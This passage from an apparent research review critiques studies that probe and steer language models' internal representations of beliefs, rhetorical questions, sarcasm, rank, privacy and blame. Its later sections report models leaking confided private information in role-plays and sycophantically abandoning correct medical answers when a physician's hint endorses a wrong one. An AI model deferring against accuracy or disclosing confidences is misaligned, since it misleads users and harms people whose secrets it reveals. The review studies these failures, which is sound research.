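The model answered poorly when Noor missed the swap. The researchers then steered the model along a direction for false statements that Noor believes. The last column shows how often the model answered correctly for both versions of a story.

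| Model | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral-7B improved substantially because it distinguished the two versions of a story far more often. DeepSeek-7B did better when the character missed the change, and so held a false belief, but worse when the character saw it. The share of stories for which it got both answers right hardly changed. On the false-belief cases alone, the two models would have seemed to benefit about equally.

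Zhu and colleagues found that their probes were fairly accurate while Mistral's answers were inaccurate. These results don't show how often the probes would be right on the items Mistral got wrong, because they tested the probes on a separate part of the data, using a story followed by a statement, whereas Mistral answered a question with two options.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the work to twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models. Probes for the character's belief did better on larger models, reaching about 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B and 60% on Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 points in the smaller Llama-2 model. Probes for the truth of the statement reached 95% even on the tiny Pythia-70M. A probe may need little more than a cue such as how often the story mentions the named item to predict that label, so its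 success is weak evidence that a model takes anyone's perspective.

The researchers conclude that the belief representations are structured and not the result of spurious correlations, partly because probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. But shuffling can't expose a cue that correlates with the real labels, as explained in the discussion of controls. Their tests of different prompts also suggest some caution, since adding ten random tokens before the statement, or an irrelevant second statement, lowered accuracy for the character's belief while accuracy for the truth stayed high.

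Steering also produced large gains in this study. Bortoletto and colleagues steered with the average difference between hidden states for correct and incorrect beliefs, which raised Llama-2-13B-chat's score for getting both versions right from 47% to 91%. Some of the starting scores, though, suggest an output bias. The base version of Llama-2-7B scored exactly 44% on all three tasks, whether the character saw the change, missed it, or both answers had to be right. A model that always chose the option in the same position would produce this pattern if the right answer was in that position for 44% of the stories. Improving such a model may involve correcting this bias as well as strengthening a belief representation.

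*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that some attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video, encode a character's belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They used a form of activation patching, swapping small parts of a model's hidden states between runs.

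One part held the colour, and replacing that part changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so it wasn't specific to beliefs. Another part, at the position of the question, determined whether the model answered with Anna's colour or the real one. If pragmatic readings work similarly, a model could hold the right reading and still select the wrong one when it answers. Steele and colleagues ran these experiments on three model families, using short template sentences about colours that didn't require the model to work out what a speaker meant.

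### Inferring a mental state and applying it

A similar gap appears in models' answers alone. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, generated by language models and judged valid by human annotators, in which someone lacks a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. The model being tested then answers three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

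The table gives results for some of the 21 models in the current version of the paper, which includes models released after the original 2024 version.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
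| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question, so GPT-4o's 15.3% on judgement reflects a systematic error. The model usually calls Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew about the mould. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls stating someone's mental state "literal theory of mind" and behaving in line with it "functional theory of mind".

The high awareness scores need careful interpretation because every story is about someone who doesn't know something, so the correct answer to the awareness question is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100%. This could explain how Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, reached 91.8% while predicting behaviour worse than chance. The same design makes "reasonable" the correct judgement every time, so a model that tended to judge any purchase of mouldy food unreasonable would score lower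 on judgement.

The researchers also found that reminding models of their own answers to the awareness question raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance, without considering that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake.

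The reminder helps because it puts the fact into the prompt. This improvement doesn't show that the model had already inferred Mary's lack of awareness when it first predicted her behaviour, since asking about awareness may have prompted the inference. Probing the hidden states during the behaviour question would test this directly, but SimpleToM did not do so.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, revisited the question with three open models, asking whether models cannot apply a mental state or have relevant knowledge but use it unreliably. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.4% of mental states but predicted only 28.9% of behaviours. Gu and colleagues' test of the same model on the same stories gave 88.1% and 38.5%. The gap was about 70 points in one study and 50 in the other, so its size evidently depends on how researchers prompt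 and score the model.

A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with brief training of a small set of added weights on a solved question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%. Putting a solved question in the prompt instead gave 66.0%, but the judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, so the example evidently didn't teach the model to apply Mary's lack of awareness wherever it mattered. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models can achieve more than ordinary prompting shows, but they don't infer that the original model had already encoded everything it needed. The reminders, examples and extra training could all have supplied part of it.

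## Are sarcasm, rhetorical questions and implicatures represented inside the model?

Kwon used templates to write almost all of the messages about birdhouses and other projects. In a study that appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026, Yao and colleagues instead probed rhetorical questions that people had posted on social media. People ask such questions to persuade or to signal a stance, not to get information. Someone who asks "Who would ever agree with this?" usually means that nobody would, even though the question looks like a request for names.

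### Rhetorical questions on Twitter and Reddit

The study used two existing datasets, in which annotators had marked each question as rhetorical or informational.

| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,997 | 971 |
| Rhetorical | 2,332 (47%) | 609 (63%) |
| Training / validation / test | 3,200 / 797 / 1,000 | 384 / 103 / 484 |
| Context | The preceding tweet | The rest of the paragraph |
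| Average length | 39 tokens | 59 tokens |

The main tests used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Logistic regression at the last token had an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit and slightly higher on Twitter. Three smaller models gave broadly similar results, although the scores for GPT-OSS-20B varied much more between layers. ModernBERT-large, which reads text in both directions and doesn't generate it, did worse. With this model, a difference-of-means probe reached at most 0.65 on Twitter and 0.70 on Reddit, compared with about 0.8 for the large generating models.

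Yao and colleagues report no text baseline, so it is unclear how well a classifier could do from the words alone. The nearest substitute is the difference-of-means score in early layers, which is about 0.60 to 0.65. The rise to 0.8 in deeper layers suggests that the model makes the distinction easier to read, but a trained text classifier might have scored well above 0.65.

They also never asked the models whether the questions were rhetorical, so the study has no wrong answers on which to test the probes and can't show that a model encodes a reading that its answer misses. A researcher could use the datasets to test this by asking Qwen3-32B whether each of the 1,484 test items is rhetorical, then checking the probe's predictions on the items the model got wrong.

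### How two probes with the same AUROC can disagree

A probe trained on one dataset also worked on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. The two probes may still detect different properties, because AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks rhetorical questions above informational ones. Two probes can do this equally well while ranking the rhetorical questions very differently among themselves.

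Suppose that two probes rank six questions about Paul's parties, where 1 is the most rhetorical.

| Question | Label | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do his parties achieve? Nothing. He hosts them to be seen hosting." | Rhetorical | 1 | 3 |
| "Why do people go? Because they're afraid to say no." | Rhetorical | 2 | 5 |
| "You call that a party?" | Rhetorical | 3 | 1 |
| "Karaoke? Seriously?" | Rhetorical | 5 | 2 |
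| "When does it start?" | Informational | 4 | 4 |
| "Which floor does he live on?" | Informational | 6 | 6 |

Each probe ranks the rhetorical question higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one rhetorical and one informational question, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. Yet their top two questions are entirely different. Probe A ranks questions that set up an argument higher, while probe B does this for short retorts.

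Yao and colleagues made this comparison by ranking the same test questions by their scores on two probes, one trained on that dataset and one on the other. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was only about 0.2 to 0.4. For the trained classifiers, the correlation between the two rankings often fell to 0.5 or lower in deeper layers. The researchers also compared the top fifth of each ranking using the Jaccard index, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which was often below 0.2. For the bottom fifth, where the questions look most informational, it was about 0.3 to 0.4.

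The probes agreed somewhat more than they would by chance about which questions were most rhetorical, but they disagreed about most of them. Each probe's top fifth of the 484 Reddit test questions contains 97 questions. A Jaccard index of 0.2 means that two of these lists share about 32 questions, a third of each list. Two random lists would share about 19, an index of 0.11.

### What did each probe pick out?

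To investigate the disagreement, the researchers ranked the Reddit questions using difference-of-means directions from layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. The table shows the three highest-ranked questions for each direction.

| Passage | Rank with Reddit direction | Rank with Twitter direction |
|---|---|---|
| An argument about human self-importance, built around questions such as "Who but us cares?" | 1 | 15 |
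| A criticism of fan fiction writers that asks "Why not?" and then answers | 2 | 108 |
| A comparison of crime in two towns that asks "why?" and then explains | 3 | 240 |
| Legal advice that ends with a joking question about drinking | 230 | 1 |
| Puzzled questions about a request to visit children | 146 | 2 |
| "Wait, what?", followed by a protest about the height of Estonia's hills | 237 | 3 |

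The Reddit direction favoured questions that advance a longer argument, while the Twitter direction favoured brief, conversational ones. The Twitter direction ranked the passage about visiting children second, apparently because of how its questions sounded, since the annotators had labelled it informational. Yao and colleagues conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that respond to different cues, and that success on a new dataset doesn't show that two probes share a direction.

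The warning about AUROC is sound, but six examples are weak evidence about what the directions mean. The researchers also measured the length of the highest-ranked passages. The top 1% averaged 189 tokens with the Reddit direction and 126 with the Twitter direction, which they take as support for their interpretation. However, both averages are at least twice the dataset average of 59 tokens, so either direction could be responding partly to length. Each top 1% average also comes from at most ten passages.

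Differences between the two directions could reflect where the question appeared as well as how people used it. The researchers placed each Twitter question after its context, so the last token belonged to the question. In a Reddit paragraph, the question could come anywhere, so the last token might belong to a later sentence.

Low agreement at the top could also come from noise. If the Reddit test set has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, about 304 of its questions are rhetorical and 180 informational. Two probes that separated these classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom, close to the reported values. Yao and colleagues suggest that agreement is lower at the top because rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. On Reddit, the larger number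 of rhetorical questions might be enough to explain the difference, but it can't be the whole explanation because they found the same asymmetry on Twitter, where informational questions are in the majority and random ordering should make the index slightly higher at the top.

A useful comparison would be two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset. If those two probes agreed no better than the Twitter and Reddit probes do, the disagreement between the Twitter and Reddit probes would be little evidence of different kinds of rhetorical question.

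Whatever its cause, the disagreement matters for any later test on a model's errors. Among the rhetorical questions that a model misreads, a probe trained on Twitter might identify most of the short retorts, while one trained on Reddit might identify most of the questions that set up arguments. Researchers therefore need to check which items each probe classifies correctly, as well as how many.

### Steering a model to ask rhetorical questions

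In an appendix, Yao and colleagues tested whether the Twitter direction affects what a model writes. They gave Qwen3-32B the context from 400 Twitter items, half of which had originally been followed by a rhetorical question, and told it to ask one short follow-up question. While the model wrote, they steered it at one layer by adding the difference between the class means, multiplied by a strength α. GPT-5.1 then rated each question from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical).

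The ratings generally rose with α and reached about 7 in several layers at α = 4.5. Of the seven layers tested, 38, 43 and 45 had the largest effects, while 31 and 56 had weak ones. Contexts that originally came with a rhetorical question led to slightly higher ratings.

The researchers don't report a comparison with random directions of the same length. In Kwon's experiments, random directions sometimes changed replies as much as the learned direction did. The instructions to GPT-5.1 also listed a persuasive tone and implied answers as signs of a rhetorical question, so a direction that merely made the model more opinionated could raise the ratings.

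Even with these controls, the experiment would test how the model writes questions, not how it interprets them. A more direct test would be to apply the direction while the model classifies someone else's question as rhetorical or not, and check whether its wrong answers change. Yao and colleagues call their steering results preliminary and caution that a feature can be linearly separable without being linearly controllable.

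### Knowing a scale without drawing the implicature

Scalar implicatures depend on words ordered by strength, such as "some" and "all". Adjectives such as "likely" and "certain" form scales too. If Barb says that rain is likely, Alan may infer that it isn't certain, because she could have used the stronger word. Not all scales work this way. Calling a film "good", for example, doesn't usually convey that it isn't excellent. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* (Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert, 2024) tested models on both the scales themselves and which ones tend to produce implicatures.

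For the first of these, they examined hidden states in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words. They made a vector for each scale by adding the vectors of its weakest and strongest adjectives. For each adjective, they ranked all the scales by the cosine between the scale's vector and the adjective's. An adjective scores 1 if its own scale comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. As a baseline, they did the same with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. The columns show the average scores on three sets of adjectives.

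| Vectors | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (no context) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| BERT-base | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that all four models encode rich information about the scales. But fastText does nearly as well, even though the models' scores come from their best layers. It beats the models in six of the twelve comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. The task is also easier than it sounds, because each scale's vector already includes two of the adjectives to be matched with it.

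The researchers also tested the models' outputs by having them complete phrases such as "warm, if not ___". An answer counted as correct if any of the model's five most likely words was on the same scale as the given adjective. BERT-large succeeded in 50% of cases on the DeMelo set and 11% on the Crowd set. These figures are much lower than its hidden-state scores, but the difference doesn't measure how much knowledge failed to reach the output, because the hidden-state test involved choosing from a list of existing scales, whereas this one required the model to find a suitable word in its whole vocabulary.

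Lin and colleagues found that the models they tested made unsatisfactory judgements about scalar diversity, even though the models' hidden states encoded the meanings of the words on the scales. This doesn't show that the models had the right reading internally and gave the wrong answer, because a model can encode that "excellent" is stronger than "good" without encoding whether a speaker who says "good" means "not excellent". Showing that a model encodes the implicature would require a probe trained to predict how often people draw it.

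Output probabilities may contain some of this information. Lin and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which how strongly GPT-2 predicted the stronger word correlated with how readily people drew the implicature. Researchers can measure that correlation without a probe, so a probe should have to predict people's judgments better than the output probabilities do before researchers conclude that the hidden states contain additional information.

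In *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave BERT and simpler models more than 25,000 generated sentence pairs and found that BERT had learned some pragmatic inferences, with weaker evidence that a bag-of-words model had. According to Lin and colleagues, BERT nearly always treated "some" as implying "not all" but treated adjectives on the same scale as if they were synonyms, so its success with one familiar pair of words evidently didn't extend to scales in general. These results come from the classifiers' answers, so they don't show what the hidden states contained.

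Probes for implicature also need suitable labels. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci object to studies that compare models with a single "correct" interpretation, because people's judgements vary widely. A probe could instead predict the proportion of people who draw the inference. If 60% of readers take "likely" to mean "not certain", a model that answers that it doesn't mean this gives the same answer as the other 40%, and it would be misleading to say that the probe corrects an error.

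### Indirect requests

Evidence about indirect requests comes mainly from models' answers. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that models understood indirect directives, such as requests in the form of statements, relatively poorly, and attributed this to a strong reliance on literal meaning. Models that understood indirect speech acts better also tended to do better on implicatures, with a correlation of 0.73, or 0.67 when direct speech acts were included. These correlations could reflect a shared skill at non-literal interpretation, or just that some models are better at most language tasks.

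A probe could help show whether models miss an indirect request or work it out and still answer literally. The items could put a remark such as "It's a bit cold in this room" in one context where the speaker wants the window closed and another where they are filling in a temperature log. No published study appears to probe current models this way and report results on the requests they misread. Choo and colleagues probed users' requests but labelled them by their literal verbs, so their results don't show whether models represent the indirect meaning.

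### Sarcasm as authors intend it and readers see it

No sound study appears to have also tested a sarcasm probe on the remarks that the same model misreads. The known weaknesses are in models' answers. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022), for example, found that models of the time did poorly on irony and humour. CEI's low scores on sarcastic remarks can't replace such a study, because its question was about emotion.

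To count a model's mistakes about sarcasm, researchers must first decide whose judgement makes a remark sarcastic. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) distinguishes sarcasm intended by the author from sarcasm perceived by the audience. Most datasets label sarcasm using hashtags such as #sarcasm or the judgements of outside annotators. Hashtags are unreliable because people also use them to talk about sarcasm, and many sarcastic remarks have none. Annotators often can't tell what the author intended.

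*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) compared sarcasm hashtags with annotators' labels in an older dataset, whose creators had removed the hashtags before showing the tweets to annotators. Of the 831 tagged tweets that were still available, the annotators had judged 486 (58%) not to be sarcastic.

To get labels from the people who wrote the tweets, the researchers asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had already posted. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to convey the same message sincerely. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, and explained that the author had berated them there. A reader or language model without this context could easily take the thanks as sincere.

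After quality checks, the dataset contained 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. Oprea and Magdy used "sarcastic" broadly. A linguist classed 324 of the 777 as sarcasm in the narrow sense, 245 as irony without an obvious target, and the rest as satire, exaggeration, understatement or rhetorical questions.

They then had three outside annotators label tweets from the dataset and compared the majority view with the authors' labels. The annotators' F-score was 0.616. The F-score combines precision P, the share of tweets called sarcastic that really are, with recall R, the share of sarcastic tweets found:

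F = 2PR / (P + R)

Existing sarcasm classifiers reached F-scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets but at most 0.364 on iSarcasm. The best result on iSarcasm is only slightly better than calling every tweet sarcastic, which would give an F-score of about 0.30 because about 17% of the tweets are sarcastic (a precision of 0.17 and a recall of 1). *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where classifiers trained on outsiders' labels fell from an F-score of 0.75 to 0.33 when tested on authors' labels. These classifiers predate current language models, but they show that a sarcasm detector can learn what looks sarcastic to annotators and still miss much of what authors mean.

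### Data for a test of misread sarcasm

A study of misread sarcasm would need to label every remark with both what its author meant and how readers took it. The model's clearest errors are on remarks that the author meant sarcastically and most readers took as sarcastic, but the model called sincere. If readers also missed the sarcasm, the text may not have contained enough information to reveal it, and the model's answer was reasonable. A probe that succeeded on such remarks might have learned which topics people tend to be sarcastic about, so researchers should report these cases separately.

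iSarcasm gives an idea of the numbers involved. If the annotators' precision and recall were about equal, they recognised roughly 62% of the sarcastic tweets, which would be about 480 of the 777. A model that misread a fifth of these would make 96 errors. A probe that was right on 80% of them would have a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%, which is precise enough to be informative. The study would also need sincere remarks that the model calls sarcastic, to expose a classifier that always outputs "sarcastic".

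The rewritten versions of the tweets could help to separate sarcasm from the message it conveys. Someone who sarcastically thanks a rude novelist and someone who complains about him directly are both annoyed. A probe for sarcasm should separate the two versions, and a probe for annoyance should give both a high score. But the rewritten tweets will also be worded more plainly, so a probe could separate the versions by style instead of sarcasm.

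To control for wording, researchers could use each author's explanation to write background for the original tweet. The thanks to the novelist could follow a sentence saying either that he had berated the tweet's writer or that he had been charming. The background should describe the event without calling the remark sarcastic, because that would put the label in the prompt. New readers should then label both versions, since the added facts may make the sarcasm obvious.

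The training and test sets should also contain different authors. Each author submitted both sarcastic and sincere tweets, which makes individual writing style a poor guide to the label. But the quality checks removed more than a third of the sarcastic tweets and almost none of the sincere ones, so many authors are left with only sincere tweets.

iSarcasm itself is now a weak choice for the final test. It has been public for years, so current models may have seen its tweets or discussions of them in training. Oprea and Magdy also promised contributors that only the tweets' identifying numbers would be public, so that people could still delete what they had written. Tweets in such datasets gradually disappear, and of the 3,200 in the older dataset they re-examined, they could retrieve only 1,832. A new study could repeat their survey with recent posts, collect readers' labels at the same time,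 and ask the model to judge both whether each remark is sarcastic and what its author meant.

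## Are power relations and politeness represented inside the model?

An employee usually has more reason than a manager to soften a refusal, so the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom. Chun and colleagues give the example of a junior employee who tells a manager, "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend." The employee might be agreeing sincerely, politely hiding reluctance, or complying with resentment. If the manager said the same sentence to the employee, it would sound more like an offer to help.

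A language model could respond to rank in three ways that are easy to confuse. It could encode who outranks whom, use rank to work out what a remark means, or defer to high-ranking people itself, for instance by dropping a correct answer when a doctor disagrees. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A model might encode that Alan is Barb's manager and still interpret "I have to work" as if he were her friend. A model that gives in to doctors may be no better at understanding their hints.

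### Reading rank from a job title

If a CEI scenario gives the roles as "employee" and "manager", a probe can identify who outranks whom by detecting which title belongs to the speaker. Any model that keeps track of who is speaking will encode that, so the probe's success would be weak evidence of social understanding. A more informative test would remove the titles and check whether the probe can still recover rank from the way the two people talk to each other. Even then, the probe would need to beat a baseline that uses only the text. Chun and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2012 that predicted power relations from emails and other workplace texts, long before current language models.

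CEI also has too few unequal relationships for this purpose. The speaker and listener are peers in 217 of its 300 scenarios. The speaker has the higher rank in 61 and the lower rank in only 22. A classifier that always predicts "peer" would therefore be right 72% of the time.

The 22 upward scenarios matter most, because Brown and Levinson's theory predicts the most care over wording when the hearer has more power. If a probe got about 70% of them right, the 95% margin of error would be

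1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 22) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points either way. The error subset would be smaller still. If Llama-3.1-70B was wrong as often on these scenarios as on the rest of CEI, it misread about 16 of them, and some of those probably have unreliable labels. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance limits analyses by power. They suggest a preliminary look at whether strategic politeness is harder to interpret when it is directed upwards, but at accuracies near 70%, a difference of up to about 22 points between the upward and downward scenarios could be due to chance.

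The annotators also rated how much in control each speaker seemed to feel, but their ratings agreed too little to be useful labels for a power probe. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, was 0.21 overall and −0.02 for strategic politeness.

### Swapping the roles

A researcher can test whether a model uses rank to interpret a remark by keeping the remark the same and reversing the roles. One version might begin "Dana manages Lee" and the other "Lee manages Dana." In both, Dana then says to Lee, "Could you look at the report before Monday?" Readers will probably hear an instruction if Dana is the manager, and a request that Lee could turn down if Lee is. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier based on word counts cannot tell them apart.

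The researcher first asks people whether Dana is giving an instruction, showing each person only one version. The researcher then trains a probe to separate instructions from optional requests, using other items that never mention rank. In those items, something else has to settle the meaning, such as an earlier agreement about who does which job. A probe trained on the swapped items could just learn to detect which person is the manager.

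The test also needs remarks whose meaning does not depend on rank. This invented example shows the increase in two probes' scores, and in the share of readers who take a remark as an instruction, when Dana is the manager instead of Lee.

| Dana's remark | Readers | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you look at the report before Monday?" | +60 points | +50 | +40 |
| "I'd use a different chart." | +55 | +45 | +40 |
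| "Could you pass the salt?" | 0 | +5 | +40 |
| "Did you see the match?" | 0 | 0 | +40 |

Probe B's score shifts more on average, but by the same amount whatever Dana says, so it is detecting rank. Probe A's score changes where the readers' interpretation changes, as a probe for the remark's meaning should.

Finally, the researcher asks the model the same question as the readers. The important failures are pairs where most readers change their answer after the swap but the model doesn't, so it is wrong about one version. If a probe gets both versions right, the hidden states carry a distinction that the answers miss. Guessing would get both right in only a quarter of pairs, and a probe that merely reverses the model's answer would always get one wrong. With 81 such pairs, an accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

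### Who may be told a secret?

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, used a similar swap to study privacy. They started from the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on who shares it, with whom, and on what terms. In one item, someone asks a coworker about Jordan's chronic illness. The person asking varies among a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger and a journalist, while everything else stays the same.

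In all four models tested, a classifier identified the category of recipient almost perfectly from the hidden states. Its accuracy dropped to 20%, the chance level for five categories, when it used only the parts of the hidden states chosen to separate kinds of information or terms of sharing. Wang and colleagues conclude that models represent these aspects of privacy independently.

But the text names the recipient, so the classifier could succeed by detecting the word "journalist". The label also records only who the recipient is, not whether telling them would be acceptable. In the Jordan example, explicit permission has been given, so telling any of the five recipients might be fine, yet the classifier still has to distinguish them. The near-perfect scores may also be unreliable, because the researchers describe testing the final classifier on held-out items but do not mention holding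 any out when they chose which parts of the hidden states to use. With 500 items and thousands of dimensions, that choice alone could separate even arbitrary categories.

Another of their probes comes closer to a social judgement. It separated acceptable disclosures, such as a doctor discussing a patient's depression with a specialist, from unacceptable ones, such as the doctor discussing it at a dinner party. On the researchers' own items, the probe's AUROC was 1.0 at the best layer. Without further training, it reached 0.84 on ConfAIde, an existing privacy benchmark, which is better evidence because the benchmark is worded differently from the researchers' items.

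Despite these results, the models often revealed secrets. In one role-play, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has confided an eating disorder. Another colleague asks over lunch whether Alex is all right. Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. On a set of ConfAIde scenarios about keeping confidences, the four models leaked in 24% to 39% of cases.

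Wang and colleagues call the difference a privacy awareness gap, but they probed the model on one prompt and tested its replies on another. They probed hidden states at the end of a prompt that explicitly asked for a privacy judgement, so the probe may have detected the answer the model was about to give. Nobody mentions privacy norms in the lunch conversation, and, as in SimpleToM, the model may make the right judgement only when asked. To find out, researchers would have to probe the hidden states during the role-play and report the results for the replies that leaked.

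The steering results are mixed as well. Adding the recipient direction alone reduced leaks by more than half on the researchers' own role-plays. On ConfAIde, at half the strength, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's leak rate from 24.1% to 62.6%. Adding directions for the recipient, the kind of information and the terms of sharing together lowered it to 2.6%. The recipient direction evidently affects what the model discloses, but its effect depends on the scenarios, so it isn't a simple measure of how far the listener can be trusted. (For the researchers' own role-plays, the paper gives the leak rate under combined steering as both 5% and 0.5%. Its stated reduction of 98.8% fits only the lower figure.)

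### Who had a duty to prevent the harm?

Rank also affects how people assign blame. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked models how responsible or blameworthy someone was for a bad outcome. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that one has workers inside. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows is involved in the strike. For each of the three, the model chooses "high", "medium", "low" or "no" responsibility, and answers a separate question about blame.

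The researchers probed for five considerations that affect human judgements of blame, including whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, probes for this duty approached 90% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For the constructed scenarios, the researchers tested the probes on event types held out of training. The probes also outperformed a TF-IDF baseline on the scenario text at most layers.

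This is partly a test of whether the model encodes rank. In the constructed scenarios, people such as supervisors and parents have a duty because of their role, so a probe could do well by detecting that the question is about a supervisor. The TF-IDF comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it used only the scenario text, which is the same for the general, the platoon leader and the soldier, while the model's prompt also named the person in question. A fairer text baseline would include the question too.

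The probe also had the advantage of reading the hidden state just before the final answer, after the model had reasoned in writing. If the model had written that the general was responsible for supervising the strike, the probe could pick up the duty from that sentence. Yu and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, which avoids this problem.

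The models' judgements agreed much less with those of two psychology experts. Grok-4.3 did best of the 32 models, with 58% of its answers matching the experts'. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B matched on 39.9% of responsibility questions and 36.2% of blame questions. Always answering "high" would match on about 43% of responsibility questions and 32% of blame questions.

The probe makes a yes-or-no judgement about duty, while the model chooses among four levels of responsibility, so the difference between 90% and 39.9% doesn't measure information that the model represents but fails to use in its answer. A model could represent the general's duty to prevent harm, and its rating of his responsibility as medium or high could still reasonably differ from the experts' rating.

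Yu and colleagues also moved hidden states along the duty direction just before the answer. At about 60% and 80% of the way through the layers, this shifted judgements as expected in all five models they probed, with more responsibility or blame when they strengthened the duty signal and less when they weakened it. The effect held up in comparison with random directions of the same length and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. This is some evidence that information about people's roles affects the model's judgement.

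The probe may instead partly detect whether the model is about to output "high", because people with a duty tend to receive more blame and the probe was trained on activations from just before the answer. Moving the activations along the probe's direction would then change the answer without changing how the model represents duty. The researchers removed overlap with the other four considerations but not with the upcoming answer. Even if the model uses duty to assign blame, that doesn't show that it uses rank to interpret what someone says.

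### Deferring to a doctor

Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, test whether the model itself defers. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. After each question, they added a hint that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a particular wrong answer was right.

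The physician's hint had by far the largest effect. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, it reduced accuracy to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma changed its answer on 291 questions after the resident's hint, 117 after the third-year student's and 68 after the first-year student's, although all four people suggested the same wrong answer.

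The effect may depend on how the prompt conveys authority. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), claims of expertise changed sycophancy by no more than 4.4 percentage points. Joswin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that that study described skill in general terms, often unrelated to the question, instead of using recognised medical titles.

#### Was the right answer erased?

Joswin and colleagues trained probes to identify the letter of the correct answer from a model's hidden states on prompts without a hint, then tested them on prompts with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% in late layers, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the hint erased the correct answer from the hidden states.

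The same result would appear if the probes had learned to detect the letter the model was about to choose. They would score well without a hint, because the model chose the correct letter on all these questions, and fail nearly every time with the hint, because the model then chose the wrong one. Joswin and colleagues argue that the correct answer had not just changed form, because a non-linear probe failed too. But neither probe was trained on hinted states, so neither could have learned a new form. Training a probe on hinted states and testing it on new questions would be a stronger test of erasure.

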